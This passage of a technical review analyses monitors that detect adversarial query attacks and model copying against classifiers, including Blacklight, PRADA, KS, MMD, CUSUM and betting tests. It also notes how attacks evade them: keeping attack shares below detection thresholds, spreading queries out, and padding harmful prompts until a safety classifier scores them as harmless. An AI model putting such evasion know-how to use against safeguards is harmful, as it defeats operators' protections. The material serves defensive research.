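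The monitor applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard check for dependence in a series. Let r_k be the correlation between each score and the score k queries earlier, n the number of scores, and h the largest gap that the test considers. The test computes

Q = n(n + 2) · Σ r_k² / (n − k), summed over k from 1 to h

If the scores are independent, all the correlations are near zero and Q is small. The test converts Q into a p-value, the probability of a Q at least this large from independent scores, and the monitor flags the group if the p-value is below 0.025. This threshold should wrongly flag about 2.5% of groups of independent scores. Lee and colleagues measured 2% when they tuned the threshold.

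The first phase can collect any fairly similar queries because the score test in the second phase discards most of the false alarms. A monitor that uses similarity alone must be limited to near-identical queries to avoid flagging ordinary bursts, which makes it easier for attackers to escape detection by spreading their queries out.

Lee and colleagues report a detection rate of 1.00 with a false-positive rate of at most 0.06, against 0.97 and 0.42 for Blacklight. The two Blacklight figures come from different image collections, however. Averaged over five attacks, the results were:

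| Images | Blacklight: detection | Blacklight: false positives | Lee and colleagues: detection | Lee and colleagues: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet | 0.91 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

The new monitor's lowest detection rate was 0.98 and its highest false-positive rate was 0.09, both for the Boundary Attack on ImageNet.

It isn't clear what the false-positive figures measure. For this experiment, the paper defines the false-positive rate as the share of flagged queries that did not belong to an attack, and the detection rate as the share that did. Those two shares must add up to one, but the reported figures don't. Elsewhere the paper uses the usual definitions, under which the false-positive rate is the share of harmless queries that are flagged. If a monitor flags 580 attack queries and 420 of a million harmless ones, its false-positive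 rate is 42% under the first definition and 0.042% under the usual one.

I expect the score test to work less well in the middle of some attacks. HopSkipJump, for example, sends long batches of noisy copies of a fixed candidate, and the scores within a batch should be nearly independent. Lee and colleagues used only the first 50 queries of each attack, which for HopSkipJump include the opening bisection, where scores change a lot.

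### Unusual spacing between queries

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes a monitor designed to detect model copying, in which a customer trains a substitute on the classifier's answers. Its results are therefore indirect evidence about query attacks, in which the attacker has a different goal and chooses queries differently.

For each new query, PRADA records the distance to the closest earlier query from the same customer that received the same label. Distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a bell curve, and Juuti and colleagues expected distances between harmless queries to do the same. Someone copying a model often starts with natural pictures, then makes artificial ones by changing earlier pictures by a fixed amount. The distances then cluster at a few values instead of forming a bell curve.

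After 100 queries, PRADA starts applying the Shapiro–Wilk test, which produces a number W between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means the distances fit a normal distribution well. PRADA raises an alarm if W falls below a threshold the operator chooses.

On a classifier of handwritten digits, a threshold of 0.96 produced no false alarms. It detected two of the copying attacks after 120 and 130 queries, soon after they switched from natural to artificial images. A third took 5,560 queries to detect because its first 5,000 were random inputs.

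Attacks on a traffic-sign classifier were harder to detect. A threshold of 0.87 again produced no false alarms, but it missed one attack because the attacker's steps were about as large as the distances between natural pictures. Raising the threshold to 0.94 caught that attack after 440 queries. At that threshold, Juuti and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but only after leaving out the sequences of pictures that a car might take while approaching a sign, which had caused many false alarms.

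The test probably would not transfer well to query attacks, because Shapiro–Wilk examines the shape of a distribution and ignores its scale. Noisy copies of one candidate are all about √2|u| apart, by the same algebra as before, so their distances could form a very narrow bell curve that passes the test. A monitor that checks the size of the distances, such as that of Chen and colleagues, would flag the same queries immediately.

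### Ordinary traffic that looks like an attack

Tests on shuffled image collections leave out benign bursts such as camera frames. Park and colleagues also tried image sequences from more realistic settings, and measured the share of harmless pictures that set off each monitor:

| Harmless traffic | Blacklight | PIHA | GWAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled ImageNet photographs | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.03% |
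| Street scenes from a moving car | 2.17% | 1.43% | 0% |
| Night-time infrared pictures from aircraft | 16.92% | not applicable | 1.29% |
| Successive movie frames showing heads | 25.47% | 26.19% | 17.99% |

PIHA relies on colour, so it can't process the infrared pictures. Blacklight flagged movie frames about 160 times as often as shuffled photographs, with the same settings. GWAD did better on every row, but still flagged more than one movie frame in six. Even a rate of 1.29% would cause about 1,100 alarms a day for a camera running at one frame a second.

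The derivation of Delta Similarity suggests one reason why video frames can fool GWAD. A fixed camera filming a still scene repeatedly sends the same picture with slightly different sensor noise. If the noise is independent from frame to frame, the queries have the form x + u₁, x + u₂, x + u₃. Delta Similarity then settles at −0.5, as it does when a HopSkipJump attack estimates a gradient, so the inputs alone don't distinguish the camera from the attacker.

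The classifier's answers might distinguish attacks from harmless sequences of similar images. Lee and colleagues built 100 harmless sequences of 50 successive camera stills and another 100 by adding independent noise to a base picture. With its default settings, Blacklight flagged 96 to 100 of the camera sequences and 76 to 97 of the noisy ones, depending on the image collection used to set up the test. The new monitor flagged none of these sequences but all 100 attack sequences. When Lee and colleagues tuned Blacklight to avoid false alarms, it also flagged no harmless sequences, but caught only 53 of the attack sequences on CIFAR-10 and 41 on ImageNet.

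This is the best evidence that a monitor can distinguish a burst from a search, but it is limited. With no false alarms in 100 sequences, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Scores from real video also drift for innocent reasons, such as a lorry crossing the scene or daylight fading, which could look like an attacker's progress. In the larger experiment that produced the 0.06 figure, Lee and colleagues shuffled the camera stills among other pictures, which removed the time order needed to reveal this problem.

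Email would pose a similar difficulty because a shop's newsletter reaches a provider as thousands of nearly identical messages that may differ only in the recipient's name or a tracking link. Chen et al. and Li et al. tested their monitors only on images and left other kinds of input to future work, so their detection rates are weak evidence of how well the monitors would work for spam filters.

### Similar to one another, or unlike the training data?

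Most of these traces concern how queries relate to one another. Juuti and colleagues write that PRADA models "how successive queries relate to each other" rather than what queries look like. If a customer sends the same training photograph 60 times, the monitor of Chen and colleagues raises an alarm, even though every query is as typical of P as an input can be. Blacklight would have no basis for flagging 60 unrelated paintings sent to a classifier trained only on photographs.

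Delta Similarity shows the separation most clearly, because the candidate x cancels out of the calculation. The value is −0.5 whether the attacker makes noisy copies of a training photograph or of random static. This also helps explain why GWAD, trained on small CIFAR-10 images, worked on large ImageNet photographs.

These monitors still use training data as a guide to the normal spacing between queries. Chen and colleagues used their training pictures to decide how close together queries could be before their monitor raised an alarm, and Li and colleagues suggest setting Blacklight's threshold in a similar way. Neither monitor measures how far a query lies from P.

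A window of queries can differ from P even if each query is typical of P. A sample of 1,500 inputs from P would contain 1,500 different pictures, so it would be very unlikely to consist of 1,500 near-copies of one ordinary photograph. A monitor would miss this difference if it checked only whether each input is typical, but could detect it by also comparing the variety of the window with that of the benign reference.

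## How can a monitor measure divergence from the training data?

A divergence monitor scores each window of queries by how far it departs from a benign reference sample, then compares the score with a threshold. The designer chooses what to measure about each query, which benign sample to use as the reference, how many queries to include in a window, and which statistic to compute. Each choice makes some attacks easier to catch and others harder.

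### What to measure about each query

If the monitor compares raw inputs, such as the pixels of a picture, a small systematic change is hard to detect, because two ordinary photographs differ from each other far more than a photograph differs from its adversarial copy.

A monitor can do better by comparing the features that the classifier itself computes. A neural network processes an input in layers. The second-to-last layer outputs a few hundred numbers, called the input's features or embedding, and the last layer calculates the scores from them. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary and adversarial pictures at several depths of a network and found the widest gap in the late layers. This makes sense, because an altered input can change the label only by changing the features.

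The option that takes the least computation is to compare the classifier's scores on incoming queries with its scores on training data. The operator has these scores even if customers see only labels. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several ways of condensing inputs across many artificial shifts in the data, and the tests that condensed them with an already trained classifier worked best.

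Monitoring a classifier's scores is a poor way to detect successful attacks, because the wrong scores they produce look ordinary. Leong added text to harmful prompts until a safety classifier scored them around 0.01, the same as harmless prompts, and a monitor of those scores almost always missed them. The queries an attacker sends while searching for a successful input are easier to detect, at least in a label-only attack, because they gather at the decision boundary, where ordinary inputs are usually scarce.

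### Training data or recent traffic?

Bar-Shalom and colleagues use a reference sample from P that the classifier never trained on. Classifiers tend to be more confident about their training examples than about new ones, so a monitor that used the training data as its reference could flag that difference in scores as a shift.

Recent traffic is closer to what customers send, but it may already contain attack queries. Liu, Guo and Dong tested this on their monitor of language-model traffic by adding attack queries to the benign reference. When these made up 1% of the reference, the monitor's detection rate for windows with a 5% attack share fell from 59.7% to 31%. When they made up 5%, the monitor flagged 62.7% of clean windows and only 0.3% of windows with a 5% attack share, because the reference now matched the attacked traffic.

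A reference sample that adds each new query has a similar problem. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) points out that queries sent after a change enter the reference and make later ones look less unusual. An operator can avoid this by keeping the reference fixed, but a fixed reference becomes outdated as ordinary traffic drifts.

### The KS statistic on scores

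The KS statistic compares the scores in the window with those in the reference:

1. For any score z, find the fraction of window scores that are at most z. Call it F_W(z).
2. Find the same fraction for the reference, F_R(z).
3. Take the largest gap between them over all values of z:

D = max |F_W(z) − F_R(z)|

Suppose 95% of a mail provider's stored messages score below 0.5, but only 80% of the messages in the current window do. The gap at 0.5 is 0.15, so D is at least 0.15.

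Even two benign samples give a D above zero by chance. If the window has n scores and the reference has m, all independent, D exceeds the following threshold in about 5% of benign comparisons:

1.36 · √(1/n + 1/m)

The 1.36 comes from √(½ ln(2/α)) with α = 0.05. With 100 scores in each sample, the threshold is 1.36 · √(2/100), or about 0.19.

An attack may not be able to move D that far. A window with attack share ρ follows (1 − ρ)P_b + ρP_a, so its true cumulative distribution differs from the benign one by ρ(F_a(z) − F_b(z)). Since F_a(z) and F_b(z) both lie between 0 and 1, the gap is at most ρ. An attack share of 10% moves the curve by at most 0.10, about half the threshold, so the attack will usually go undetected even if every attack query has an extreme score.

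Larger samples lower the threshold. The table assumes that the window and the reference are the same size. It shows how many attack queries are needed to raise the true gap to the threshold when the scores of those queries are as unusual as possible.

| Queries in each sample | 5% threshold | Attack queries needed | Attack share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 20 | 20% |
| 1,500 | 0.05 | 75 | 5% |
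| 10,000 | 0.019 | 193 | 1.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 609 | 0.6% |

As the window grows, detection requires a smaller share of attack queries but a larger number of them. A large window therefore helps against an attacker who sends a steady fraction of all traffic, and hurts against one who sends a fixed number of queries and stops. A larger reference always helps, but even an unlimited one only lowers the threshold for 1,500 queries from 0.05 to 0.035.

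In the spammer's search from the second section, messages four to ten all scored between 0.6875 and 0.71875. Among 1,500 messages, those seven make up 0.47%, so they can raise the gap by at most 0.0047, less than a tenth of the threshold. The KS statistic depends on how many scores lie below each point, so how tightly a few of them cluster barely affects it.

The same seven messages stand out if the provider judges each account separately. With seven scores against 1,500, the alarm threshold is about 0.5. If 99% of ordinary messages score below 0.6875, the gap is 0.99 and the alarm goes off. An honest shop whose newsletters always score around 0.69 would also set it off.

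A classifier with many categories gives each query many scores. Bar-Shalom and colleagues describe the usual approach, which is to run one KS test per category and divide the permitted 5% by the number of tests. For the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, this raises the factor from 1.36 to about 2.30, and the threshold for two samples of 100 from 0.19 to 0.33. Separate tests also miss changes in how the scores vary together. If the "cat" and "dog" scores keep their usual distributions but start rising and falling in step, none of the tests will detect the change.

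Comparing every window with a large reference set is slow. In a timing simulation by Bar-Shalom and colleagues, the KS tests took 95 seconds to compare a window of ten pictures with a million stored ones. Their alternative took under a thousandth of a second. It stores ten confidence levels in advance, each with a lower bound on the fraction of benign inputs that should reach it, and checks whether the window falls short of those bounds. Because it checks only for shortfalls, it would miss a window of inputs that the classifier labels with unusually high confidence.

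### MMD on features

MMD works on whole lists of features. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two points are. The most common is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|² / 2σ²)

Similarity is 1 for identical points and falls toward 0 as points move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how far apart two points can be and still count as similar. Operators often base it on the median distance between benign points. Liu, Guo and Dong also do this, but they average four kernels with bandwidths of half, one, two and four times that value, so the result depends less on a single choice of bandwidth.

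The squared MMD then combines three averages:

MMD² = (average similarity between two queries in the window) + (average similarity between two queries in the reference) − 2 × (average similarity between a window query and a reference query)

Suppose two ordinary pictures have an average similarity of 0.4. The squared MMD for a window of ordinary pictures is then 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.8 = 0. For a window of near-copies of one typical photograph, it is about 1 + 0.4 − 0.8 = 0.6, so MMD can detect a window with too little variety.

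A low attack share weakens this signal more than it weakens the KS signal. If the attack queries alone would give an MMD² of 0.6, a window with an attack share of ρ gives 0.6ρ², which is only 0.0015 at a share of 5%. But the chance variation in MMD² between benign samples shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the window size. In one set of tests by Liu, Guo and Dong, increasing the window from 100 queries to 1,500 raised the detection rate at a 5% share from 1.2% to 74.4%.

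How well MMD detects a difference depends heavily on its kernel. In theory, a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels can distinguish any two distributions given enough data, but it failed to distinguish adversarial pictures from ordinary ones when Gao and colleagues repeated earlier experiments on CIFAR-10. They explain that the kernel treats all regions of the data alike instead of concentrating on those where the two sets differ, so it needs a great many samples.

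Their own kernel multiplies a similarity based on the classifier's features by one based on the pixels. They tune it to make the difference between the two sets as large as possible relative to its random variation. Tuning and testing on the same queries would exaggerate the difference, so they tune on one part of the data and test on the rest. This leaves only part of the window for the test.

A kernel built on features misses any change that doesn't affect the features, and it also responds to harmless changes that do, such as a new phone camera.

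### Class-by-class means and covariances

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *D-ADD*, compare simpler summaries of the features. Their detector looks for customers who are copying an image classifier, but the method applies to any set of queries:

1. Using the training data, calculate the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the features for each class. The covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.
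2. Store the features and predicted labels of each account's latest N queries. For a new account, fill the window with random training examples so that its first queries don't cause a false alarm.
3. Group the stored queries by predicted label, and calculate the mean and covariance of each group.
4. For each class c, measure the squared Fréchet distance between the reference (r) and the account (a):

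d_c = |μ_r − μ_a|² + tr[Σ_r + Σ_a − 2(Σ_r Σ_a)^½]

5. Add up the distances, weighting each by the fraction of the account's queries that fall in that class.

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a single feature with standard deviations s_r and s_a, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_a)² + (s_r − s_a)², so it measures how much the average and the spread have changed.

Comparing queries with the training data class by class can keep a monitor from flagging a customer just for submitting only pictures of cats. That customer's queries look unusual compared with the training data as a whole, but they may be ordinary compared with the cat pictures in it. The weighting limits the influence of classes with only one or two queries.

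This method cannot distinguish two distributions with the same mean and covariance, however different their shapes. Mei and colleagues also mostly use small windows of 16 or 32 queries per account. With ten classes, 16 queries leave fewer than two per class on average, far too few to measure spread in hundreds of dimensions, so differences in means probably account for most of the measured divergence. A larger window would measure spread better but make the monitor slower to react.

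The method also assumes that honest customers' queries resemble the training data more than attackers' queries do. This is reasonable for model copying, because someone who already had the training data would have little need to copy the model. It is less reasonable for a query attack, which may start from an ordinary photograph and make only tiny changes to it.

To tolerate honest customers with different cameras or backgrounds, Mei and colleagues move each query's features part of the way towards the class centres, giving the most weight to the classes that the classifier thinks most likely. If the classifier is certain of its answer and the adjustment is set to one half, the distance to that class's centre halves. The adjustment also reduces this distance for adversarial examples that the classifier labels with confidence.

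### Setting a threshold without attack examples

An operator usually has plenty of benign traffic and few or no recorded attacks. Liu, Guo and Dong therefore base their threshold on how much benign samples differ from one another:

1. Put 80% of the benign queries in a reference pool and keep the other 20% for checking.
2. Draw two random batches from the pool, each the size of a window, and calculate their MMD².
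3. Do this 1,000 times. Set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the results, the value that only 5% exceed.
4. Compare each new window with 20 random batches from the pool, average the 20 results, and raise an alarm if the average exceeds the threshold.
5. Measure the false-positive rate on windows drawn from the 20% kept aside.

By design, 5% of the single comparisons exceed the threshold, but the monitor flagged only 0.3% of benign windows. This is probably because averaging 20 comparisons removes some of the random variation that the threshold allows for.

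The same method works for any statistic, including KS and the Fréchet distances. Mei and colleagues vary it by choosing the threshold according to how much accuracy on benign test pictures they are willing to lose, since their system gives random labels to the queries it flags.

Calibrating a threshold on benign traffic is difficult at very low false-positive rates. To find a threshold that one benign window in 1,000 exceeds, an operator needs at least several thousand independent windows. At 1,500 queries per window, that means millions of queries, and drawing repeatedly from a smaller pool adds little new information. Random draws also break up bursts of benign queries, so the resulting batches vary less than real windows do.

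### When queries depend on one another

The KS threshold formula and the random batches both treat queries as independent. Suppose a window of 1,500 queries contains 100 nearly identical frames of each of 15 scenes. If all the frames of a scene get the same score, the window carries no more information than 15 pictures. The correct KS threshold is then about 0.35, and an operator who used 0.05 would get a false alarm almost every time.

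MMD tests often set their threshold by permutation. The test pools the window and the reference, shuffles them, splits them into two new groups and recalculates MMD². It repeats this many times and raises an alarm if the original value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones. This is valid if the order of the queries carries no information. With the 15 scenes, though, shuffling spreads each scene's frames across both groups, so the groups look much alike and the threshold is too low.

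Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, developed a remedy for data such as audio recordings, where each measurement depends on those just before it. The wild bootstrap leaves the queries in order and multiplies their contributions by random numbers. If x_i and y_i are the i-th queries in two samples of equal size, each pair (i, j) contributes

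H_ij = k(x_i, x_j) + k(y_i, y_j) − k(x_i, y_j) − k(y_i, x_j)

The average of these terms is MMD². To simulate how it varies between benign samples, the test generates a series of multipliers:

W_t = e^(−1/l) · W_(t−1) + √(1 − e^(−2/l)) · ε_t

Each ε_t is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and l controls how slowly the multipliers change. With l = 20, multipliers 20 places apart still have a correlation of about 0.37. The test subtracts the average multiplier from each one, multiplies each H_ij by W_i · W_j, and averages the results. It repeats this with new multipliers and uses the 95th percentile of these averages as its threshold. Neighbouring queries get similar multipliers, so runs of similar frames vary together in the simulation as they would in real traffic.

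Gao and colleagues made four adversarial copies of each photograph with Square Attack and found that ordinary MMD tests falsely detected a difference between samples from the same source more than 5% of the time. The wild bootstrap brought the rate back to normal. For a monitor of live queries, it mainly helps by reducing false alarms from bursts of benign queries, since an alarm about a window of attack pictures is correct anyway.

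The correction makes attacks harder to detect, because the threshold rises for every window with dependent queries, including an attacker's. The theory also requires the dependence to fade as queries get farther apart, so it doesn't cover a camera that films the same empty room all day. The multipliers are similar only for neighbouring queries, so near-copies scattered among other customers' traffic would still be treated as independent. Sorting the window by account before testing should help.

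### Testing again and again

At a 5% false-positive rate per window, a monitor that tests 100 independent benign windows a day will raise about five false alarms a day, and has a 99.4% chance of raising at least one. Overlapping windows give correlated results, so their false alarms come in clusters, but they still accumulate.

One solution is to calibrate for the whole period of use. Leong ran the KS monitor over 50 streams of benign scores, recorded the highest value of D in each stream, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of these maxima. This accounts for overlap, but only for streams as long as those in the calibration. With 50 streams, the threshold also depends on the two or three highest maxima. The resulting false-positive rates ranged from 2% to 9.5% across four classifiers, against a target of 3%.

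CUSUM, which dates from 1954, keeps a running total instead of judging each window afresh. In a simple version, s_t is the score of query t, μ is the average benign score and b is a small allowance:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + s_t − μ − b)

The monitor raises an alarm when the running total S_t passes a limit h. Suppose μ is 0.10, b is 0.02 and h is 5. Benign queries lower the total by 0.02 on average, so it stays near zero. If an attack raises the average score to 0.15, the total grows by about 0.03 per query and reaches the limit after about 170 queries. If the attack raises the average to 0.40, the total reaches the limit after about 18. This CUSUM only detects increases, so the operator needs a second total to detect attacks that lower scores.

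In Leong's simulation, CUSUM took about 930 queries to detect an attack that made up 4% of traffic, while a KS monitor with a window of 100 needed a share of 20% to be reliable. The simulation used artificial scores and started each detector when the attack began, so it is fairly weak evidence about real traffic.

CUSUM is practically certain to raise a false alarm eventually, and false alarms accumulate as it keeps running. Its usual guarantee concerns the average run length, which *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) defines as the expected time to an alarm when nothing has changed. With an average run length of 10,000 queries, a service that receives a million queries a day should expect about 100 false alarms a day.

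Betting tests, also called test martingales, give a stronger guarantee. The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets on each query before seeing it. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, describe bets on the rank p of each new score, meaning the fraction of benign scores that are no higher. Ranks of benign queries average ½. The monitor chooses a stake η, and each query multiplies its wealth by

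1 + η(p − ½)

On benign traffic, no betting strategy can increase the wealth on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is therefore at most α. If an operator raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs.

If the attack queries all have ranks of about 0.9 and the stake is 1, each multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and nine in a row bring it past 20. When they make up only 10% of the traffic, the average rank is 0.54, and the wealth takes roughly 340 queries to reach 20 even with the best possible stake. Halving the share roughly quadruples the delay, so at 5% it takes about 1,300 queries.

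These figures assume that the operator knows the benign distribution exactly. With a finite reference, the average benign rank may be slightly above or below ½, and a monitor could grow rich by betting on that error. Liu, Prinster and Orabona build on a method that charges each bet a fee to cover it. One standard fee, for a reference of n scores, is proportional to

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the accepted chance that the reference is worse than the fee allows for. With 1,000 reference scores and δ = 0.05, this is 0.043, and a bet pays off only if the average rank differs from ½ by more than that. The 10% attack share moves the average by 0.04, so the monitor would never be expected to catch it, however long it ran. With 10,000 reference scores the fee falls to 0.014, and it would.

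A monitor that keeps betting on benign traffic also loses wealth before an attack starts, and having to win it back delays detection. In simulations of a sudden shift, an existing betting test had a median delay of 24 queries when the shift came immediately and 216 when it followed 4,000 benign queries. Liu, Prinster and Orabona divide the initial wealth among many bettors that start at different times, so one always begins just after the shift with its share intact. Their delay grows only with the logarithm of the number of benign queries before the shift. They prove that some growth of this kind is unavoidable for any monitor that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

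A betting test can also change what it measures. Zhou and colleagues note that a narrow measure catches the expected shift quickly but misses others, while a broad one catches more kinds of shift but takes longer. Their monitor uses past queries to learn a function that should give high values after a change, then bets that the next query's value will exceed the average over a benign calibration set. Because the monitor chooses each function before the next query arrives, it can keep adapting without invalidating the test. With a finite calibration set, the false-alarm guarantee is only approximate.

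Both versions assume that benign queries are independent. If nine nearly identical camera frames each have a rank of 0.9, a stake of 1 raises the wealth above 20, even though the nine frames provide little more evidence than one.

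## How many wrong answers can a small divergence hide?

If a monitor could measure the divergence between the query stream and the training distribution exactly, and the result was tiny, the classifier's error rate on the stream would be close to its error rate on the training distribution. That rules out a collapse in accuracy, but an attack could still succeed because the attacker may need only one wrong answer.

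### The total variation bound

The total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

An event here is any set of inputs, such as "pictures of cats" or "messages that score above 0.7". The distance is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they have no inputs in common.

Take a fixed classifier f, and assume that each input has a correct label that never changes. Let E be the set of inputs that f mislabels. The error rate on P is then P(E), and the error rate on a stream with distribution Q is Q(E). Since E is an event like any other, the gap between its two probabilities is at most the total variation distance:

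Q(E) = P(E) + [Q(E) − P(E)] ≤ P(E) + TV(P, Q)

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives this bound and derives a sharper one. If correct labels can change, for instance because a provider starts to count political newsletters as spam, the bound also has to include the difference between the old and new labels, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains.

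If benign queries follow P and a share ρ of the stream is hostile and follows P_a, the whole stream follows (1 − ρ)P + ρP_a. The probability of any event A then differs from P(A) by ρ|P_a(A) − P(A)|, which is at most ρ, so the error rate can rise by at most ρ. The table compares this limit with the number of queries a KS test would need to detect the same shift, assuming the 5% threshold from the previous section, samples of equal size, and attack queries with the most unusual scores possible.

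| Attack share | Extra wrong answers per 10,000 queries, at most | Queries needed in each KS sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 370 |
| 1% | 100 | 37,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 3.7 million |
| 0.01% | 1 | 370 million |

A shift of 0.0001 can include one successful attack in every 10,000 queries. At that rate, attackers could succeed 37,000 times before the KS test had enough data to detect the shift.

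The queries an attacker makes while searching for a successful example usually cause far more divergence than the example itself. An average Boundary Attack makes 14,720 queries, about 1.5% of a stream of a million. In a transfer attack the search happens elsewhere, and the one finished example shifts the same stream by at most 0.000001. An attacker who submits random pictures until the classifier gets one wrong causes no shift, because those errors already count towards P(E).

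The bound is more useful against an attacker who wants many wrong answers. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, point out that an attacker who has found one error can repeat it. A spammer whose message gets through might send it 100,000 times in a stream of a million. This can raise the error rate by up to ten percentage points, but the divergence must rise by at least as much as the error rate does.

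But no practical monitor measures total variation. The KS statistic on scores covers only events of the form "the score is at most z", so the true KS gap cannot exceed the total variation distance and may be far below it. A small KS gap therefore does not limit the error rate. The attacks that Leong built to score like harmless prompts show how this can happen. Estimating total variation directly is also hard with finite samples, as *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) notes. Two batches of photographs from the same source will normally have no photograph in common, so a naive comparison would put their distance at 1.

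### Large shifts that do no harm

Suppose a classifier reads handwritten digits with a 1% error rate, and a new customer starts sending it cleanly printed ones. If the training data contained no printed digits and they now make up 40% of the traffic, the total variation distance is 0.4, and the bound allows an error rate of up to 41%. But if the classifier reads every printed digit correctly, its error rate falls to 0.6%.

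The bound is so loose because it allows the classifier's mistakes to fall anywhere, including on the inputs that have become more common. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) calls it "over-pessimistic" for this reason. Ben-David and colleagues give a sharper bound by considering only the events on which two classifiers from a given class disagree. If the correct labeling rule belongs to the class, E is one of these events, because f and the correct rule disagree there. The largest change in probability over such events can then replace the total variation distance. A new background that affects no classifier in the class would not contribute to this change.

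This version is hard to use as a monitor because all known algorithms for computing it take exponential time, even for linear rules, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a cut-off. Recent theory instead lets the classifier decline to answer.

### Refusing individual inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the correct labeling rule belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension, d. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. Cut-offs on a single score have a VC dimension of 1, because no cut-off can call a low score spam and a higher one legitimate. Linear rules with nine features have a VC dimension of 10.

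The defender has n labeled examples from P and receives n test inputs without labels. An attacker who knows everything about the classifier may replace any of the test inputs with anything at all. The defender sees the whole batch before deciding which inputs to answer, using an algorithm called Rejectron:

1. Train a classifier h that labels all the training examples correctly.
2. Look for another rule in the class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, counting only disagreements on inputs not yet refused.
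3. Refuse every input on which the two disagree, and go back to step 2. Stop when no such rule exists.

The correct rule is always one of the candidates in step 2, because it agrees with h on the training examples. If h answered more than a fraction ε of the test inputs wrongly, the correct rule would disagree with h often enough to keep the algorithm going. So when Rejectron stops, at most a fraction ε of the test inputs receive wrong answers. Rejectron never refuses a training example, which makes it unlikely to refuse many new inputs from P.

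With probability at least 1 − δ, both the share of wrong answers and the share of ordinary inputs refused are at most

√((2d/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

For d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 1%, this comes to about 5.9%. To bring both rates down to 1 in 10,000, the defender would need about 74 billion training examples and as many test inputs. The algorithm can also trade one rate against the other. If the defender accepts refusing up to 10% of ordinary inputs, about 53 million of each would be enough to keep the rate of wrong answers at 1 in 10,000. No amount of data gives a useful guarantee of zero errors, because that requires ε to be below 1/n, and the limit on refusals then exceeds 100%.

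The refusal rate on the attacked stream itself has no fixed limit. As *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) explains, P and Q may be very different, and the defender may have to refuse most of Q. Goldwasser and colleagues prove instead that

refusals on Q ≤ refusals on P + TV(P, Q)

Total variation now limits the number of unanswered queries instead of the number of wrong answers. If the stream diverges by 0.2, the operator may refuse up to an additional 20% of the queries.

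Rejectron also responds to both signals a monitor can look for. It can reject inputs far from the training data, as well as a dense cluster of test inputs that lie close to the training data but that some plausible rule would label differently than the classifier does. Each input in such a cluster may look ordinary by itself.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested this idea on handwritten letters. Half of the test inputs were ordinary. The other half contained, for each of eight letters, 3,000 barely altered copies of one misread example. An existing method that decides what to refuse from training data alone failed on the copies. A simpler method related to Rejectron, which trains a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, achieved a low error rate while refusing few ordinary letters. This was an easy case, because the second classifier could learn from thousands of copies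 of each mistake. If the attacker had sent each misread letter once, it would have had only eight hostile inputs to learn from.

Step 1 requires finding the best rule in a class, which is computationally intractable in the worst case even for simple classes. The VC dimension of a modern neural network can be in the millions, which makes the formula useless at realistic sample sizes. If the best rule in the class has an error rate of η on both distributions, no method can guarantee that wrong answers on the stream and refusals on P both stay below √(η/8), which is 10% when η = 8%.

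The algorithm must see a whole batch, which is a particular problem for a live service, where an attacker reads each answer before choosing the next query. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that an operator who must answer immediately could run the algorithm daily and inspect the inputs it refuses. This could reveal a repeated spam message, but the attacker would already have the answers.

Rejectron's search for a rule that disagrees with h is also the main inspiration for *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022), which develops a test for shifts that hurt the classifier rather than for any shift.

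### Accepting or rejecting a whole window

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the defender reject an entire set of test inputs. Their algorithm must have two properties, each with high probability:

- Soundness: if it accepts the test set, its classifier has an error rate of at most ε on the test distribution.
- Completeness: if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

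Ordinary divergence monitors usually limit only false alarms. For example, Bar-Shalom and colleagues prove a bound that a window from P is very unlikely to violate. The absence of an alarm doesn't limit the classifier's error rate.

Soundness holds for any test distribution, but the algorithms of Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan need a simple class of rules and training inputs with a known, well-behaved distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction. Testing directly whether two distributions are close can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of features, so their basic method compares only the averages of individual features, and of products of several features, between the test and training data. If these all match, any polynomial with few enough factors per term behaves about the same on both sets. The algorithm fits such a polynomial to the training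 labels and classifies by its sign.

For linear rules with p features, a refined version runs in time p^O(log 1/ε), so the exponent grows as the permitted error rate shrinks. For some other classes, every algorithm with these two properties takes time exponential in p, although ordinary learning is faster.

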